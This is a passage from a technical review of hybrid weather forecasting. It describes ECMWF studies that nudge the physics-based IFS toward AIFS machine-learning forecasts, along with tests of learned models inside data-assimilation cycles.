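Weather centres can also use a learned model without putting a network inside the host's feedback loop. In spectral nudging, they first run a complete forecast with a data-driven model. They then run the physics-based model while pulling its largest weather patterns gently towards that forecast. Polichtchouk, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts*, tested this at ECMWF with a version of AIFS, the centre's data-driven forecasting system. Once the pull has reached full strength, it adds this tendency to the IFS:

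−(X − X_AIFS) / 12 hours

Here X is the IFS's temperature (adjusted for humidity) or its vorticity, and X_AIFS is the AIFS forecast of the same quantity. The pull acts only on wavelengths above about 2,000 km and only below the tropopause.

AIFS finishes its forecast before the nudged run begins, so the IFS can't change the network's inputs. Developers also don't have to convert a 12-hour error into a per-step correction, because the nudging depends on the difference between the two models at each step.

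Nudging can still cause problems that appear only in a live run. When the developers also nudged divergence, forecasts of tropical surface pressure got worse, so they stopped nudging it. The forecasts got worse because the six-hourly AIFS output samples the 12-hour atmospheric tide only twice per cycle, too seldom to capture its shape.

Across 644 ten-day forecasts from June 2024 to February 2026, nudging extended the range of skilful forecasts by up to 1.5 days in the tropics and by 12 to 18 hours elsewhere. In the tropics, errors in upper-air temperature and wind fell by up to 20 per cent. The largest gains were in the region where ECMWF had to switch off its learned correction. Nudging stops at the tropopause because AIFS performs less well in the stratosphere, where the learned correction helped most consistently. The two methods might work well together, but neither group reports a run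 that combines them. Nudging increased the computation needed for the IFS run by 13 per cent.

*Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (Polichtchouk, Lang and colleagues, 2026) applied spectral nudging to an ensemble, a set of 50 slightly different forecasts whose spread indicates the uncertainty. It pulled each member towards its own AIFS member, which largely preserved the ratio of spread to error. The gain in forecast skill was up to two days in the tropics and about half a day elsewhere.

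The measured improvement also depended on the reference. For surface variables such as temperature two metres above the ground, nudging reduced the RMSE of single forecasts by up to 8 per cent against ECMWF's analysis but by 3 to 5 per cent against weather stations. For the ensemble, the improvements were up to 15 per cent against the analysis and 1 to 3 per cent against stations. The AIFS versions were trained partly on ECMWF's analyses, so nudging may also pull the IFS towards errors in those analyses.

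Stations also add noise, because they measure one point while the model predicts the average over a grid cell. If this mismatch is as large as the forecast error, a real 8 per cent reduction in forecast error appears as about 4 per cent. The drop for the ensemble is harder to explain this way, because the mismatch would have to be at least about twice the forecast error.

Rare failures are harder to assess. Polichtchouk, Clare and colleagues counted forecast busts, six-day forecasts whose large-scale pattern bears little resemblance to what happened. Nudging reduced them from six to three over Europe, from 14 to nine over North America and from 12 to five over East Asia. Together, the three regions make a fairly convincing case that nudging helps, but the European fall from six to three could easily be chance. Even those six busts took 21 months of daily forecasts to collect, so a three-month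 trial would have produced about one.

Nudging depends on a learned model that may become outdated. When the developers fine-tuned AIFS on analyses up to 2023 instead of 2020, forecasts improved by up to 10 per cent. The improvement could have come from newer data or from more data, but the developers expect to retrain the model periodically. Operators can switch nudging off and return to the ordinary IFS, but only if it remains in good condition.

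Nudging makes that harder to check, because it can hide faults in the host. The developers deliberately changed a setting in the convection scheme in a way that makes large-scale forecasts worse. With nudging on, the damage to upper-air temperature and wind was still visible but about half as large. They therefore recommend continuing to test changes to the physics without nudging.

### Replacing the host

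Removing the physics-based model altogether also removes the interaction between host and network. In the nudging study, AIFS on its own was about as accurate as the nudged IFS outside the tropics and kept an advantage of about a day within them, but it produced smoother weather and storms that were too weak. The gap between offline and online results can still appear if the learned model has to produce its own starting states, because it must then work inside an assimilation cycle.

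In *Assimilating Observed Surface Pressure into ML Weather Prediction Models*, Slivinski, Whitaker and colleagues (2024) tested this with real observations of surface pressure. Every six hours, they ran 80 slightly different forecasts and updated them with the observations. The system had to infer the rest of the atmosphere from how other variables changed with surface pressure across the forecasts. For example, if forecasts with a surface pressure 1 hPa lower also have the 500 hPa level 8 metres lower, an observation that lowers the estimated pressure by 1 hPa also lowers the estimated height of that level by 8 metres.

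GraphCast, two other fully learned models and the deterministic version of NeuralGCM all became unstable within four weeks. Small-scale noise grew from cycle to cycle in the fully learned models. The deterministic NeuralGCM started with smaller errors than the physics-based comparison model but failed within two weeks. Only a version of NeuralGCM with built-in randomness kept running. The study reports its errors as about 20 per cent larger than the physics-based model's in one place and 30 to 40 per cent larger in another.

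Slivinski and colleagues traced the problem to how the models handle small differences between forecasts. When they changed the starting state to fit a single pressure observation, the physics-based model produced a gravity wave. GraphCast produced none and spread the change too far upwards. Developers had optimised these models for accurate forecasts days ahead, but forecast accuracy doesn't measure whether small differences grow realistically. This kind of assimilation needs realistic growth, so the fourth premise failed.

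In the same study, filtering the noise out of GraphCast's updates stabilised it. Its short forecasts then fitted the surface pressure observations about as well as the physics-based model's did, but its errors in the 500 hPa height were nearly three times as large. An operator who monitored only the observations that the system assimilates would have missed the problem.

More recent evidence is more favorable to learned models in a smaller role. In *Ensemble Covariance Propagation with Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*, Toedtli, Ahijevych and colleagues (2026) used a physics-based model for the main forecast and GraphCast only for a 20-member ensemble, which estimated how errors in different variables are related. They compared this with a system that used the physics-based model for both. Every six hours, they shifted the ensemble so that its average matched the main analysis,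 which kept errors in GraphCast's average from building up.

The system ran for a month without becoming unstable, using a much wider range of observations, including satellite data. Its six-hour forecasts were generally more accurate than those of the all-physics system, measured against another forecasting system's analyses. Near the top of GraphCast's atmosphere, however, they became worse about two days into the run, which a single forecast from a good starting state might not have revealed. The study differed from the earlier test in its observations, its resolution and the role of the learned model, so it doesn't show which change prevented the instability.

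The results also depend on the assimilation settings. *Bridging Artificial Intelligence and Data Assimilation* (2025) examined how stability changes with covariance inflation, which artificially widens the spread of the ensemble. Earlier studies had needed more inflation for learned models, but Toedtli and colleagues found that the same inflation setting worked best for both of their systems.

ECMWF's 4D-Var needs the forecast model's derivatives. Toedtli and colleagues cite work by Tian and colleagues (2026) that found unphysical features in the derivatives of learned models, but also case studies in which such derivatives agreed well with those of a physics-based model. It is therefore too early to say whether learned models could replace the IFS in 4D-Var.

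ECMWF runs AIFS operationally, as a single forecast and as an ensemble, alongside the IFS. Farchi and colleagues date this to 2025, while Polichtchouk, Clare and colleagues give February 2024 for the single forecast. The later date is more likely, because Slivinski and colleagues still described the system in December 2024 as running in parallel with the operational one. ECMWF still needs the physics-based model, since the forecasts in the nudging study started from its operational analysis, which relies on the IFS. The 2026 studies treat the learned correction and spectral nudging as candidates for future operational use.

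Climate modelling is further behind. *AI and climate modeling update* (Gavin, 2026), a November post on the blog RealClimate, describes hybrid climate models as still mostly experimental, partly because learned components crash or give nonsensical results more often than conventional ones. Fully learned atmosphere models do well on the short forecasts they were built for, but when a comparison project raised ocean temperatures uniformly, their responses differed widely and were mostly unreliable.
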